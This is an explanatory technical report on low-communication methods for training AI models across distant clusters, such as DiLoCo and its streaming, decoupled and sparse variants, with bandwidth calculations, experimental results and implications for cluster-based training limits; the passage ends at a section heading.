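# Low-communication training of AI models across distant commercial clusters

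## Why large models are trained in one place, and what training limits count

Low-communication training is a family of methods for training one AI model on several groups of chips that exchange data rarely, in compressed form, or both. In ordinary training, thousands of chips work on the same model and pool their results every few seconds. That takes very fast connections, so developers have mostly put all the chips for a large model in one cluster, a group of chips on one local network. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo ("Distributed Low-Communication" training), the best known of the newer methods. It lets distant clusters work separately for up to several hundred steps at a time.

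If such methods work at large scale, a company could spread a training run over several places with spare electricity, and a government could combine clusters that their owners built for other purposes. The methods would also complicate proposals to limit AI training by treaty, because some proposals focus on large clusters, which are hard to hide.

### One training step

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, plus a fixed procedure for combining them with text to predict what comes next. Training starts from random weights and improves them in small steps. In each step, the chips run a batch of text, usually millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), through the model and measure how far its predictions are from the real text. A second calculation then runs backward through the model, using about twice as much computation as the first, and finds the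 change to each weight that would reduce the error. The list of these changes, called the gradient, has one number per weight, so it is as long as the model itself. Most of the difficulty of training over long distances comes from the gradient's size.

Training steps have to happen in order, because each one starts from the weights the last one produced, but the work within a step can be divided. In the simplest scheme, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model, called a replica, and processes its own part of the batch. Different text gives different gradients, so the replicas would drift apart if each group applied only its own. To prevent this, the groups exchange and average their gradients before updating any weights, and every replica applies the same average. The replicas then have identical weights, which match, apart from rounding, what a single large enough chip would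 have computed from the whole batch.

### Ways of dividing the work

This scheme is called data parallelism. Two other schemes split the model instead of the data. Tensor parallelism splits the multiplications inside each layer among several chips, which must combine their partial results before the next layer can start. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip or group of chips a set of consecutive layers, and each passes its intermediate results to the next.

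The three load a link very differently. Suppose two sites share a batch of 4 million tokens while training a model with 100 billion parameters and 80 layers. Between layers, 10,240 numbers represent each token, and every number is stored in 16 bits. Under data parallelism, each site sends one gradient per step, or 1.6 trillion bits. Tensor parallelism in its usual form needs four exchanges per layer, counting both the forward and backward calculations, and each exchange covers every token. The total is about 210 trillion bits each way, and the chips sit idle while they wait. Tensor parallelism therefore needs by far the fastest links, and engineers normally keep it among chips in the same rack or close to it.

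Pipeline parallelism sends comparatively little data between sites. The intermediate results cross the boundary once going forward and once coming back, about 0.7 trillion bits in each direction. Traffic also shrinks relative to computation as models grow, because widening the layers raises traffic in proportion to the width but raises computation with its square (Epoch AI, *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*, 2025). In addition, no site has to hold the whole model. However, each site depends on the other's output in the middle of every step, so a delay at one soon stalls both.

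Large runs combine all three. Between sites, they usually use data parallelism because it needs only one exchange per step. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 this way among neighbouring buildings, according to *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, an analysis by the nonprofit institute Epoch AI.

### The traffic of one ordinary step

In data-parallel training, two sites send each other a full gradient at every step. A gradient of 100 billion numbers at 16 bits each is 1.6 trillion bits. If a step lasts 10 seconds, the link must carry 160 billion bits per second (160 Gbps) continuously in each direction. With more sites in a ring, the load on each link stays roughly the same.

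Even that is a minimum, because it assumes the exchange overlaps completely with the computation. Epoch AI plans more cautiously and limits the exchange to 5% of the computing time, so a run would take at most 5% longer even with no overlap. Under that limit, the same model needs 3,200 Gbps.

The table compares the 1.6 trillion bits with some typical links. The home connection's capacity comes from Epoch AI's article on internet training, and the other capacities come from its study of power.

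| Link | Capacity | Time to send 1.6 trillion bits |
|---|---|---|
| MAREA, a transatlantic cable, in full | 200,000 Gbps | 0.008 seconds |
| All outside ports of one rack of 72 Nvidia chips | 28,800 Gbps | 0.06 seconds |
| One of those ports | 400 Gbps | 4 seconds |
| A company's internet connection | 10 Gbps | 160 seconds |
| Upload from a home | 0.06 Gbps | 7.4 hours |

A single rack can therefore send the gradient out many times within one step, and a large data centre has thousands of racks. The company internet line is 16 times too slow for a 10-second step, and the home line is about 2,700 times too slow. Distance itself matters much less. Light in fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre, so a signal crosses 4,800 km in 24 milliseconds. That delay is negligible for one exchange per step, but not for the hundreds that tensor parallelism requires.

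A developer can allow more time to send each gradient by using a bigger batch, which takes longer to process but produces a gradient of the same size. This works up to the critical batch size, beyond which extra text in a step improves the weights very little. For a hypothetical run on 2,000 trillion tokens, Epoch AI extrapolates a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens. At that size the run takes about 1.8 million steps, and to finish in 100 days the chips must complete one every 4.8 seconds. Adding chips shortens the step further and requires a faster link. A slow connection therefore hinders the largest runs most, at least as long as the replicas exchange gradients at every step.

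### Three settings

People use "decentralised training" for quite different arrangements of distant chips. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) usefully distinguished distributed training, in which a central body coordinates one run across physically distant clusters, from decentralised training, in which a community supplies the machines and no central body coordinates them. They added that no project was yet fully decentralised in this sense, since a company or server still organised the work. A more practical, looser definition of decentralised training is training on machines that many independent contributors supply over the internet, whoever organises it. Epoch AI uses "decentralized" for both kinds, which explains the titles of its two articles.

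Distributed training itself covers two situations that differ greatly in their links, so there are three settings to keep apart.

**Campuses joined by dedicated fibre** are under the control of one company, which reserves the cables between them for training. It can lay new cable or activate "dark fibre", the unused strands that already run across the United States. For a run that would draw 10 gigawatts, Epoch AI sketched a network of 23 sites with links of 6 million Gbps, and estimated that the network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres. Links that fast allow ordinary training, which synchronises at every step, to work over thousands of kilometres. A company with the money and permits, and some tolerance for engineering trouble, therefore doesn't strictly need low-communication methods. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large campuses while they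 can find the power for them, because long links add points of failure.

**Commercial clusters joined by ordinary long-distance links** are professionally run and reliable, but their owners built them to serve separate customers, and only business internet lines or leased capacity connect them. Epoch AI calculates that a site on a 10 Gbps line with a 100-millisecond delay could send the gradient of a model with at most 560 million parameters in under a second. Leading models are hundreds or thousands of times larger. A state that wanted to pool the clusters on its territory would probably start from this setup.

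Volunteers' machines on the internet have even slower links and differ from one another, and their owners can switch them off or send back false results. Epoch AI calculated how long it would take to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, over such links. At 60 Mbps and 32 bits per number, one ordinary exchange would last about eight days, and the whole run of about 235,000 steps would take around 5,000 years.

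### How large runs and sites are now

The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP, or single arithmetic operations on a chip, over the whole of training, including any later fine-tuning. For a language model, the total is about six FLOP per parameter per token, two for the forward calculation and four for the backward one. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count. Where a developer has not published enough for this calculation, outsiders multiply the number of chips by their speed, the training time and a guess at the share of the chips' capacity that was used. The results can be rough. In the database behind Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, "confident" means that an estimate is probably right to within a factor of three, and "speculative" means within a factor of 31.

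The largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵, according to Epoch AI's estimates. Leading developers rarely publish such numbers, so the Grok 4 figure is best read as a minimum for the largest run. Some 2026 runs are probably several times larger, since xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

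A site's computing capacity is commonly measured in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes the calculation, which divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. The unit doesn't account for memory or network connections, so two sites with the same count may not be equally good for training.

Epoch AI estimates that the largest operating AI site in late November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with 1,246 megawatts of power for its computing equipment and about 1.475 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, came second in computing capacity, with 1.019 million. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator and are close together, as a rule of thumb less than 10 km apart. It found that the record for a single site has doubled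 every seven months since August 2024, so these rankings go out of date quickly.

If the chips at Colossus 2 ran at 30% of their peak 8-bit speed, a common planning assumption, they could complete all of Grok 4's training in about a week. In 100 days they could complete a run about 15 times larger. In practice nobody gives a whole site to one run for that long, and Colossus 2 has several users, including Anthropic. Still, the owners of the biggest campuses could fit any publicly known run inside one of them. Low-communication training matters more to those who have no such campus, and to companies whose next run needs more power than they can get in one place.

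### What a limit can count

A limit on training can apply to the total FLOP of a run or to the size of a cluster. Total FLOP is a rough guide to how capable the model will be and doesn't depend on where the chips are. But inspectors can't observe it from outside, so they have to rely on the developer's records or on estimates with the wide margins described above, often only after the run is over. A cluster threshold makes any group of chips above a stated size subject to registration or monitoring. Clusters are much easier to find. Satellite pictures show the cooling equipment, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts its estimates of a site's power within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Authorities could also register a cluster before anyone trains on it.

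A cluster threshold works only if large training runs need large clusters. That assumption has two parts, and the first is that a large run needs many chips because it has to finish in a limited time. A small cluster could in principle match a large one by running for years, but chips and training methods improve so fast that a developer who started later would overtake it. Epoch AI puts the longest worthwhile run at about nine months. With chips running at 30% of peak speed, a run the size of Grok 4's would need at least 36,000 H100-equivalents to finish in that time. That minimum applies whether the chips are in one place or spread across several sites.

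The second part, that those 36,000 chips must be in one place, depends on the links between clusters. Suppose a rule covered every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents. Four clusters of 9,000, each below the threshold, could do the same run together if they could train one model over ordinary lines without losing much efficiency. Kryś and colleagues use the term "compute structuring" for deliberately dividing a run among several cloud providers to escape oversight. A limit on total FLOP would still apply to the combined run, but to enforce it, the authorities would first have to discover that the four clusters were training the same model.

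## How low-communication training works

Low-communication methods combine the sites' results once every H steps, instead of averaging gradients at every step. H is called the synchronisation interval. Between synchronisations, each replica trains on its own share of the text, so the replicas temporarily differ.

### Local SGD

The simplest such method is local SGD. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the basic training rule, which subtracts from each weight its gradient times a small number called the learning rate. In local SGD, several workers start from the same weights and apply this rule separately. After every H steps, they average their weights and continue from the average. If H is 1, this is ordinary data-parallel training, because averaging the weights after a single step from a common start gives the same result as averaging the gradients. If H is the number of steps in the whole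 run, the workers average only once, at the end.

Averaging weights mostly works when the copies of a model start from the same weights and stay close together. Two networks with different random starting weights can learn the same task in incompatible ways, and their average is usually useless. The proof in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little* (Stich, 2018) relies on the copies staying close. The distance between a worker and the average grows at most in proportion to H and to the learning rate. While that distance is small, the workers' gradients are almost as useful as gradients from one common point, so K workers progress about K times as fast as one.

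The proof allows workers to synchronise at intervals, H, of the order of √(T/(Kb)) steps, where T is the total number of steps, K the number of workers and b the number of examples each worker processes per step. Ignoring constants, eight workers that take a million steps with 256 examples each could synchronise about every 22 steps. But the proof covers only convex problems, in which the error is shaped like a single bowl, and training a neural network isn't a convex problem. How large H can be for a language model therefore has to be found by experiment.

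### DiLoCo

Most earlier work on neural networks had kept H at 20 or below, according to Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*. They raised it to 500. Their method comes from federated learning, which trains models across many separate devices or institutions without collecting the data in one place, and it uses two optimisers, one inside each replica and one for the shared model. A round goes as follows:

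1. Every site copies the shared weights, θ.
2. Each replica takes H inner steps on its own data and arrives at its own weights, θᵢ.
3. Each site subtracts the new weights from the old ones. The difference is its outer gradient.
4. The sites exchange their outer gradients and average them.
5. The outer optimiser uses the average to update θ, and the next round starts from there.

The inner optimiser is AdamW, the usual choice for language models. For every weight it keeps a running average of the gradient and another of the gradient's square, and it uses them to give each weight a step of suitable size. The outer optimiser is Nesterov momentum, which keeps a decaying sum, m, of past outer gradients. With R replicas, steps 3 to 5 are

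$$\Delta_i = \theta - \theta_i, \qquad \bar{\Delta} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} \Delta_i$$

$$m \leftarrow \beta m + \bar{\Delta}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,(\bar{\Delta} + \beta m)$$

Douillard and colleagues set the outer learning rate α to 0.7 and the momentum β to 0.9.

If α is 1 and β is 0, the last formula reduces to plain averaging of weights, since θ minus the average of (θ − θᵢ) is the average of the θᵢ. Momentum adds in outer gradients from earlier rounds, so the shared model moves faster in directions that stay consistent from round to round. If a component of the average outer gradient is the same in every round, m builds up to 10 times that component, and each update then moves the weights 7 times as far in that direction as plain averaging would. Updates for a component that reverses its sign every round stay about the same size as with plain averaging.

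Why Nesterov momentum helps so much is less certain than how it is calculated. Douillard and colleagues chose it because it did best in their trials, where plain averaging with a tuned learning rate and an outer version of Adam both did poorly. They suggest that its correction is especially useful when one outer gradient covers hundreds of steps. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) also found a benefit from outer momentum in a different setup, described in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*. When they removed it from the training of a model with 512 million parameters, the model's final loss (its prediction error on unseen text) rose from 2.760 to 2.868.

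An outer gradient has one number per weight, so it is the same size as an ordinary gradient. Each site keeps its AdamW running averages and does not send them. DiLoCo therefore reduces communication only by having sites exchange data less often.

### Average traffic and waiting time

In the earlier example, two sites trained a 100-billion-parameter model in 10-second steps. Exchanging gradients at every step took 160 Gbps in each direction. With H = 100, the sites exchange 1.6 trillion bits every 1,000 seconds, which averages 1.6 Gbps. If they also send each number in 4 bits instead of 16, the average falls to 0.4 Gbps.

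These averages are misleading for DiLoCo in its original form, because the replicas stop training during the exchange and can't take the next step until they have the new shared weights. On a link of exactly 0.4 Gbps, the 4-bit exchange would last 1,000 seconds, as long as the training before it, and the chips would be idle half the time. The table applies Epoch AI's 5% limit on communication time.

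| Method | Bits per exchange, each way | Average rate | Link needed to keep waiting to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, 16 bits per number | 1.6 trillion | 160 Gbps | 3,200 Gbps |
| H = 100, 16 bits | 1.6 trillion | 1.6 Gbps | 32 Gbps |
| H = 100, 4 bits | 0.4 trillion | 0.4 Gbps | 8 Gbps |

A company's 10 Gbps internet line would thus be just enough for the 4-bit version, with 40 seconds of waiting for every 1,000 seconds of training. It would not be enough for a model ten times larger with steps of the same length, because the wait would grow to 400 seconds. The average rate, 4 Gbps, would still be well within the line's capacity, but the line would be used only during those 400 seconds and not during the 1,000 seconds of training.

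### Streaming DiLoCo

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) uses that empty time by splitting the model into fragments and exchanging each on its own schedule. With H = 100 and two fragments, the sites exchange the first at steps 100, 200 and so on, and the second at steps 150, 250 and so on. Each fragment still trains for 100 steps between exchanges, so the total traffic doesn't change, but the bursts are smaller and more frequent. With the three-layer fragments used in the paper, peak traffic for a 24-layer model falls to an eighth.

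The replicas also keep training while a fragment is in transit. A replica sends its outer gradient for the fragment, takes a few more steps, and then applies the averaged result. Its copy of the fragment has changed by then, so the replica blends its own weights with the shared ones, for instance by taking the midpoint. Delays of up to 10 steps barely affected the loss. The paper advises a maximum of 5, because longer delays saved hardly any more time in its simulations.

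Finally, the sites send each number in 4 bits, one for the sign and three for the exponent. This leaves no bits for the mantissa, so each number is rounded to a positive or negative power of two. The replicas convert the numbers back to 32 bits before adding them, and the rounding did not measurably harm the model.

Suppose the 80 layers of the example are divided into 20 fragments of four layers. Every five steps, the sites exchange one fragment of 5 billion numbers, or 20 billion bits. Sending it over the next five steps takes a steady 0.4 Gbps with no waiting, so the link needs capacity only for the average rate. If the fragment had to arrive within a single step, the link would need 2 Gbps. These figures are for two sites. In a ring of n sites, each link carries 2(n − 1)/n times as much, so eight sites would need 0.7 Gbps.

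The paper's simulation points to similar rates. Streaming DiLoCo needed 1 to 5 Gbps to keep the chips computing 95% of the time for models of 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, while ordinary data parallelism needed 100 to 300 Gbps. The simulation left out delays inside each site, so real runs would do somewhat worse.

Streaming also reduces the memory DiLoCo needs on the chips. Ordinary training with AdamW stores three numbers per weight: the weight itself and two running averages. DiLoCo adds the last shared version of the weight and the outer momentum, which increases this memory by two-thirds. Because Streaming DiLoCo needs these extra numbers for only one fragment at a time, it can keep the rest in the host computer's ordinary memory. For a model with 100 billion parameters, this adds only about 20 GB on the chips to the 1,117 GB needed for ordinary training.

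*Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reduces waiting in another way. Each replica mixes its weights with those of a few others instead of computing an exact average. Some of this mixing happens while training continues, and the rest happens during a shorter pause that brings the replicas closer together. The length of the pause is adjustable, but training becomes somewhat less stable if it is too short.

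### Decoupled DiLoCo

In Streaming DiLoCo, all replicas still have to take the same number of steps in the same time. If one site slows down or fails, the others soon have to wait for it. This matters more in larger runs because failures are more frequent. If each chip fails once a year on average, a run on 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, which a Google team published in April 2026, removes this dependence. The paper calls each replica with its chips a learner. Each learner trains at its own pace, without waiting for the others, and reports its progress to a central synchroniser, or "syncer", a program on ordinary processors that holds the shared weights and the outer momentum. The syncer collects fragments from the learners, merges them, performs the outer update and sends the result back. Each learner overwrites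 its copy of the fragment when the new one arrives. In the experiments, the model had 24 fragments and H was 24, so one fragment was due at every step.

Three rules determine how the syncer merges a fragment.

**Minimum quorum.** The syncer goes ahead with a merge as soon as a minimum number of learners have reported. In most experiments this number was one. A learner that is late or has failed has no influence on that merge.

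**Grace window.** With a quorum of one, a fast learner could update the shared model almost alone. The syncer therefore waits a little longer for more learners if it has time. Suppose a step takes 10 seconds and a fragment is due back after two steps. If reaching the quorum takes 1 second and the exchange takes 9, then 10 of the 20 seconds are left over, and the syncer can spend most of them waiting without delaying any learner. In a test on two generations of Google's chips, average scores on text benchmarks were 51.4 without the window, 55.3 with it, and 54.4 when the syncer waited for every learner.

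**Token-weighted merging.** Some learners will have processed more text than others since the last merge. Each learner's weight in the average is its number of tokens multiplied by its tokens per step:

$$w = \text{tokens} \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{steps}}$$

A learner that took half as many steps as its peers, with batches of the same size, gets half their weight. One that took the same number of steps with batches half the size, perhaps because some of its chips had failed, gets a quarter of their weight. The second factor reflects the assumption that an update from a few large batches is more reliable than one from many small batches.

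The team also changed how the learners' outer gradients are averaged. These gradients were almost at right angles to one another. The average of M such vectors is shorter than each of them by a factor of about √M, so adding learners shrinks the outer step. For most of the model, the syncer therefore averages the gradients' lengths and directions separately, then recombines them. With 16 learners this gave clearly better models than direct averaging, but with 8 the difference was small.

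A learner that has been away for a long time copies the current weights and AdamW's running averages from a healthy learner. The returning learner stores the syncer's updates while the copy is in transit and applies them once it arrives. New learners can join mid-run in the same way. Because the outcome of each merge depends on which learners reported in time, the syncer records the order of events, and engineers can use this record to repeat a run exactly.

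In simulations with 1.2 million chips and one failure per chip per year, eight learners achieved a goodput (the share of allotted chip time spent on useful steps) of 88%. Ordinary data parallelism reached 58%, even with software that lets the remaining chips continue after a failure. However, traffic is somewhat higher than with H = 100. At H = 24 and 4 bits per number, the running example would average 1.7 Gbps.

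### Compressing the exchange

The other way to reduce traffic is to make each message smaller. Rounding numbers to fewer bits has a limit, which seems to be about 4 bits for plain DiLoCo. In the Decoupled DiLoCo experiments, validation loss rose by 32% at 2 bits and by 83% at 1 bit.

A sender can also leave out most of the numbers by using top-k selection, which transmits only the k entries with the greatest magnitude in each group. The Streaming DiLoCo experiments showed that this works badly on its own. An entry that is always slightly too small to be selected never reaches the other replicas, even though it might have added up to a large change over many rounds.

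Error feedback corrects this. Each replica keeps a buffer of everything it hasn't sent, and adds the buffer to its next outer gradient before choosing what to send. Suppose an entry in the outer gradient is 0.3 in every round and the replica sends only values above 1. If the buffer keeps 95% of its content from one round to the next, the entry plus its buffered value grows to 0.59 in the second round, 0.86 in the third and 1.11 in the fourth, when the replica sends it.

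SparseLoCo, the method of Sarfi and colleagues, combines all of these techniques with DiLoCo's long intervals. Each replica i carries out

$$e_i \leftarrow \beta e_i + \Delta_i, \qquad \hat{\Delta}_i = Q(\text{Top-}k(e_i)), \qquad e_i \leftarrow e_i - \hat{\Delta}_i$$

Here e is the buffer, β is 0.95, and Q rounds each selected number to one of four values, which takes 2 bits. The sites then average the compressed messages and subtract the average, multiplied by a learning rate, from the shared weights. Because β is below 1, the values in the buffer shrink slightly each round, so a little information is lost, but most of it is eventually sent. *Covenant-72B* (2026), the report on a public run that used SparseLoCo to train a 72-billion-parameter model, describes the buffer as preventing any loss of information.

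The outer update has no momentum term, which is surprising because momentum helped DiLoCo. Sarfi and colleagues first tried adding top-k selection to DiLoCo while keeping its momentum, but the results were poor with or without error feedback. They suspect that momentum kept repeating the few large entries that top-k selected, until those dominated the updates. They then noticed that the error buffer already does much of what momentum does, since it is also a decaying sum of past outer gradients. The main difference is that the replica removes the largest entries from the buffer when it sends them.

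In one experiment, each DiLoCo replica kept its own momentum, and the largest 25% of its momentum entries were deleted after every round. The final loss was 2.761, almost the same as normal DiLoCo's 2.760. Although the experiment used a small model with H = 15, it is good evidence that a replica doesn't need a complete momentum buffer.

Each value takes so few bits that most of a message consists of addresses, which identify the entries being sent. SparseLoCo divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and selects entries within each block. A plain address in a block takes 12 bits, six times as many as the value. When the sender keeps 128 entries per block, or about 3%, a better encoding reduces the address to 6.6 bits. For the model with 512 million parameters, each message was then 17 MB, compared with about 1 GB for a 16-bit gradient. Each replica sent 163 of these messages instead of 2,445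 gradients, so it sent nearly 900 times less data over the whole run than in ordinary training.

That saving shrinks as the interval grows, because a replica changes more of its weights over more steps and has to send a larger share of them. The savings from sending fewer entries and from sending them less often therefore can't simply be multiplied. With H = 100 and eight replicas, SparseLoCo had to send 12.5% of the entries to match DiLoCo. In the running example, that comes to about 80 billion bits per message, or 0.08 Gbps on average. This is one-fifth of what sending every number in 4 bits would take, which is a useful saving but far smaller than at short intervals.

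Another drawback of sparse messages is that each site's download traffic can grow with the number of sites. Full-length outer gradients can be added up as they pass around a ring, which keeps the traffic per link nearly constant as sites are added. But with sparse messages, different replicas select different entries, and in the simplest implementation each site has to download every other site's message. With 20 replicas, a site would upload 0.08 Gbps and download about 1.5 Gbps.

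*DeMo* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024), which predates SparseLoCo, uses similar compression, but its workers exchange data at every step. Each worker keeps its own momentum and sends only a compressed extract of it. The worker divides the momentum into blocks and applies a discrete cosine transform, the operation behind JPEG images, which rewrites each block as a sum of wave patterns. It sends the strongest patterns and subtracts them from its momentum, so the momentum also serves as the error buffer. For a model with about 1 billion parameters, this reduced the data per step from 2,417 MB to 55 MB with no loss of accuracy. The same ratio would reduce the running example from 160 Gbps to 3.7 Gbps. The workers still have to wait for one another at every step, so DeMo suits links with limited capacity better than links with long or irregular delays.

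### Splitting the model over slow links

All the methods so far are forms of data parallelism and require every site to hold the whole model. If a model is too big for one site, the sites have to use pipeline parallelism instead. In the running example, they would send about 66 Gbps of intermediate results in each direction. That is less than the gradient traffic of ordinary training, but synchronizing less often can't reduce it, because no site can complete a training step alone.

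This traffic shrinks relative to computation as models grow. Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) call this the square-cube law in *SWARM Parallelism*. In their simplified pipeline, each stage multiplies two n × n matrices and sends the product to the next stage. The multiplication takes time proportional to n³, but the product has only n² entries. Doubling n therefore makes the computation take eight times as long and the message four times as large, which leaves twice as much time to send each bit. In real language models, the batch doesn't grow with the width, so the exponents are about 2 and 1, but doubling the width still doubles the time per bit.

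The Streaming DiLoCo paper uses the same law to explain why larger models in its simulation sometimes needed less bandwidth. The argument is weaker there because, in data parallelism, traffic and computation per token both grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so making a model wider doesn't by itself reduce the bandwidth it needs. The links get more time only if each step takes longer, either because batches are bigger or because the developer doesn't add chips as fast as the model grows.

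SWARM was designed for cheap machines that may disappear at any moment. A fixed pipeline would stop whenever a machine dropped out. In SWARM, several machines serve each stage, and each small batch can take a different route through them. Faster machines receive more batches. If a machine doesn't respond, the batch goes to another at the same stage, and machines move between stages when one lacks capacity. Training can continue as long as every stage has at least one working machine. After enough batches, the machines at each stage average their gradients. With 8-bit compression, Ryabinin and colleagues trained a language model with 1 billion parameters over connections of less than 200 Mbps. The model reused its layers; without this sharing, it would have had about 13 billion parameters.

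Techniques for compressing gradients don't work well when intermediate results need stronger compression. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) explains that gradients contain a lot of redundancy, whereas intermediate results contain little, and that errors in intermediate results accumulate from layer to layer. The paper's solution is to change the model so that its intermediate results are easy to compress, an approach the group at Pluralis Research also calls Protocol Models.

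In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each layer adds something to a running list of numbers for every token. In the running example this list has 10,240 entries. Two matrices in each layer produce the additions. Ramasinghe and colleagues force these matrices, in all layers, to write only within one small subspace, a set of perhaps 100 directions out of the 10,240. The running list then consists of the token's starting values and a sum that lies entirely in the subspace. The next site can look up the fixed part of the starting values for itself. The sender subtracts that part and transmits about 100 coordinates, and the receiver rebuilds the full list:

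$$\text{send } (X - S)\,U, \qquad \text{rebuild } X = \big[(X - S)\,U\big]\,U^{\top} + S$$

X holds the full lists, S holds the parts the receiver can look up, and the columns of U are the chosen directions, which all sites have. The same method works for the gradients on the way back.

The rebuilding is exact only because the model has less freedom than a normal one. Only experiments can show whether such a model learns as well. The authors argue that these matrices drift towards a few dominant directions during normal training anyway, and they let the subspace change slowly during training. They report up to 100 times less traffic with no loss in learning, over connections as slow as 80 Mbps. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model with its layers spread over four regions. At that ratio, the running example would need about 0.7 Gbps, roughly as much as the DiLoCo variants. A later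 paper, *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), reports that a public run has used this compression and describes pipeline training over the internet as well established. However, an 8-billion-parameter model is small, and nobody has shown that a leading model would learn as well under the restriction.

A commercial cluster with thousands of chips can hold a model with a trillion parameters. The weights and AdamW's running averages take about 12 bytes per parameter at 32 bits per number, so such a model needs 12 TB, the memory of 150 Nvidia H100 chips, plus more for intermediate results. That is too much for a volunteer with one or two chips. A commercial cluster would normally do better with DiLoCo and its relatives than with a pipeline between sites, since its chips could then work for many steps without exchanging data with other sites. Pipelines between sites would be useful mainly for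 bringing in much smaller clusters.

### What stays inside each replica

DiLoCo divides a training run among several clusters, but within each cluster training works as before, with chips exchanging data at every step. Douillard and colleagues note in the original paper that each worker still needs its chips in one place, though fewer of them by a factor equal to the number of workers. In the running example, tensor parallelism alone would need 21,000 Gbps, and none of the methods above makes that possible over a long-distance line.

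Each replica's chips must also have enough memory for the whole model, or for their share of the layers if several sites form a pipeline. The run needs at least as much computation as it would without low-communication training. Eight sites could share the 36,000 H100-equivalents needed for a run the size of Grok 4's, but each would have to be a training cluster with a fast internal network.

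## Controlled experiments on model quality

Training over slow links is only worthwhile if the model turns out about as good as one trained in a single cluster. To test this, researchers train the same model twice on the same number of tokens, once with ordinary data parallelism and once with separate replicas. Both runs use the same number of FLOP, so any difference in quality comes from the method or random variation. Most studies compare final loss, and some compare standard benchmark scores.

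In most of these experiments, the replicas were not far apart. This hardly matters for model quality, because a replica that exchanges updates every 30 steps learns the same thing whether the next replica is 10 metres or 1,000 km away. Distance does affect training speed, and claims about speed come from simulations unless the clusters were far apart.

The original 2023 DiLoCo paper found that training with eight replicas and H = 500 did about as well as ordinary training for models of up to 400 million parameters. A year later, Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann reproduced the method in open-source code, OpenDiLoCo, and extended it to 1.1 billion parameters. The Streaming DiLoCo paper reported similar quality at about the same scale with its staggered 4-bit exchanges. None of this work established how the gap to ordinary training changes with model size or the number of replicas.

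### The scaling-law study

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, both in the ordinary way and using DiLoCo with one, two, four and eight replicas and H = 30. Each model saw about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the lowest loss from a given amount of computation, so the 2.4-billion-parameter model trained on 48 billion tokens. The team tuned the learning rates and batch size separately for each method and size, which makes the comparison unusually fair.

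They also trained models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters, on 80 billion and 200 billion tokens respectively. A full search for the best settings would have taken too much compute at these sizes, so they used settings predicted from the smaller models and at most four replicas. The table gives the loss of ordinary training and how far DiLoCo's loss was above or below it.

| Parameters | Ordinary training | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
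|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 180 million | 2.950 | −0.2% | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.460 | −0.4% | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not run |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not run |

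More replicas mean a higher loss at almost every model size, but the gap narrows steadily as models grow, up to 2.4 billion parameters. The single-replica column shows ordinary training plus DiLoCo's outer momentum step every 30 steps, with no other replicas to exchange updates with. That step alone improved the model slightly at every size. A developer with one big cluster could use it too, so single-replica DiLoCo is the stricter comparison for a run split across distant clusters.

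#### What eight replicas cost

These percentages look tiny, but loss falls so slowly with computation that small differences are expensive to make up. A more useful number is the compute penalty, the factor by which a scattered run needs more computation than a single-cluster run to reach the same quality. Charles and colleagues fitted one formula to all their DiLoCo results, with N parameters and R replicas:

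$$L \approx 19.2 \; N^{-0.0985} \; R^{\,0.0116}$$

Because tokens here grow in proportion to parameters, computation grows as N². Offsetting a loss that is higher by a factor r therefore takes r^(2/0.0985), or about r²⁰, times as much computation. A loss 1% higher takes about 22% more computation to offset.

Epoch AI interpreted this study as showing that going from one replica to eight requires about 1.5 times the compute. That figure is near the middle of the range implied by the study's tables. In the fitted formula, eight replicas raise the loss by 2.4%, which corresponds to a compute penalty of 1.6 times. The measured losses give penalties of 2.2 times for the 35-million-parameter model, 1.5 at 550 million and 1.35 at 2.4 billion. Compared with ordinary training rather than single-replica DiLoCo, the penalty at 2.4 billion is about 1.25 times.

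#### How well the curves extrapolate

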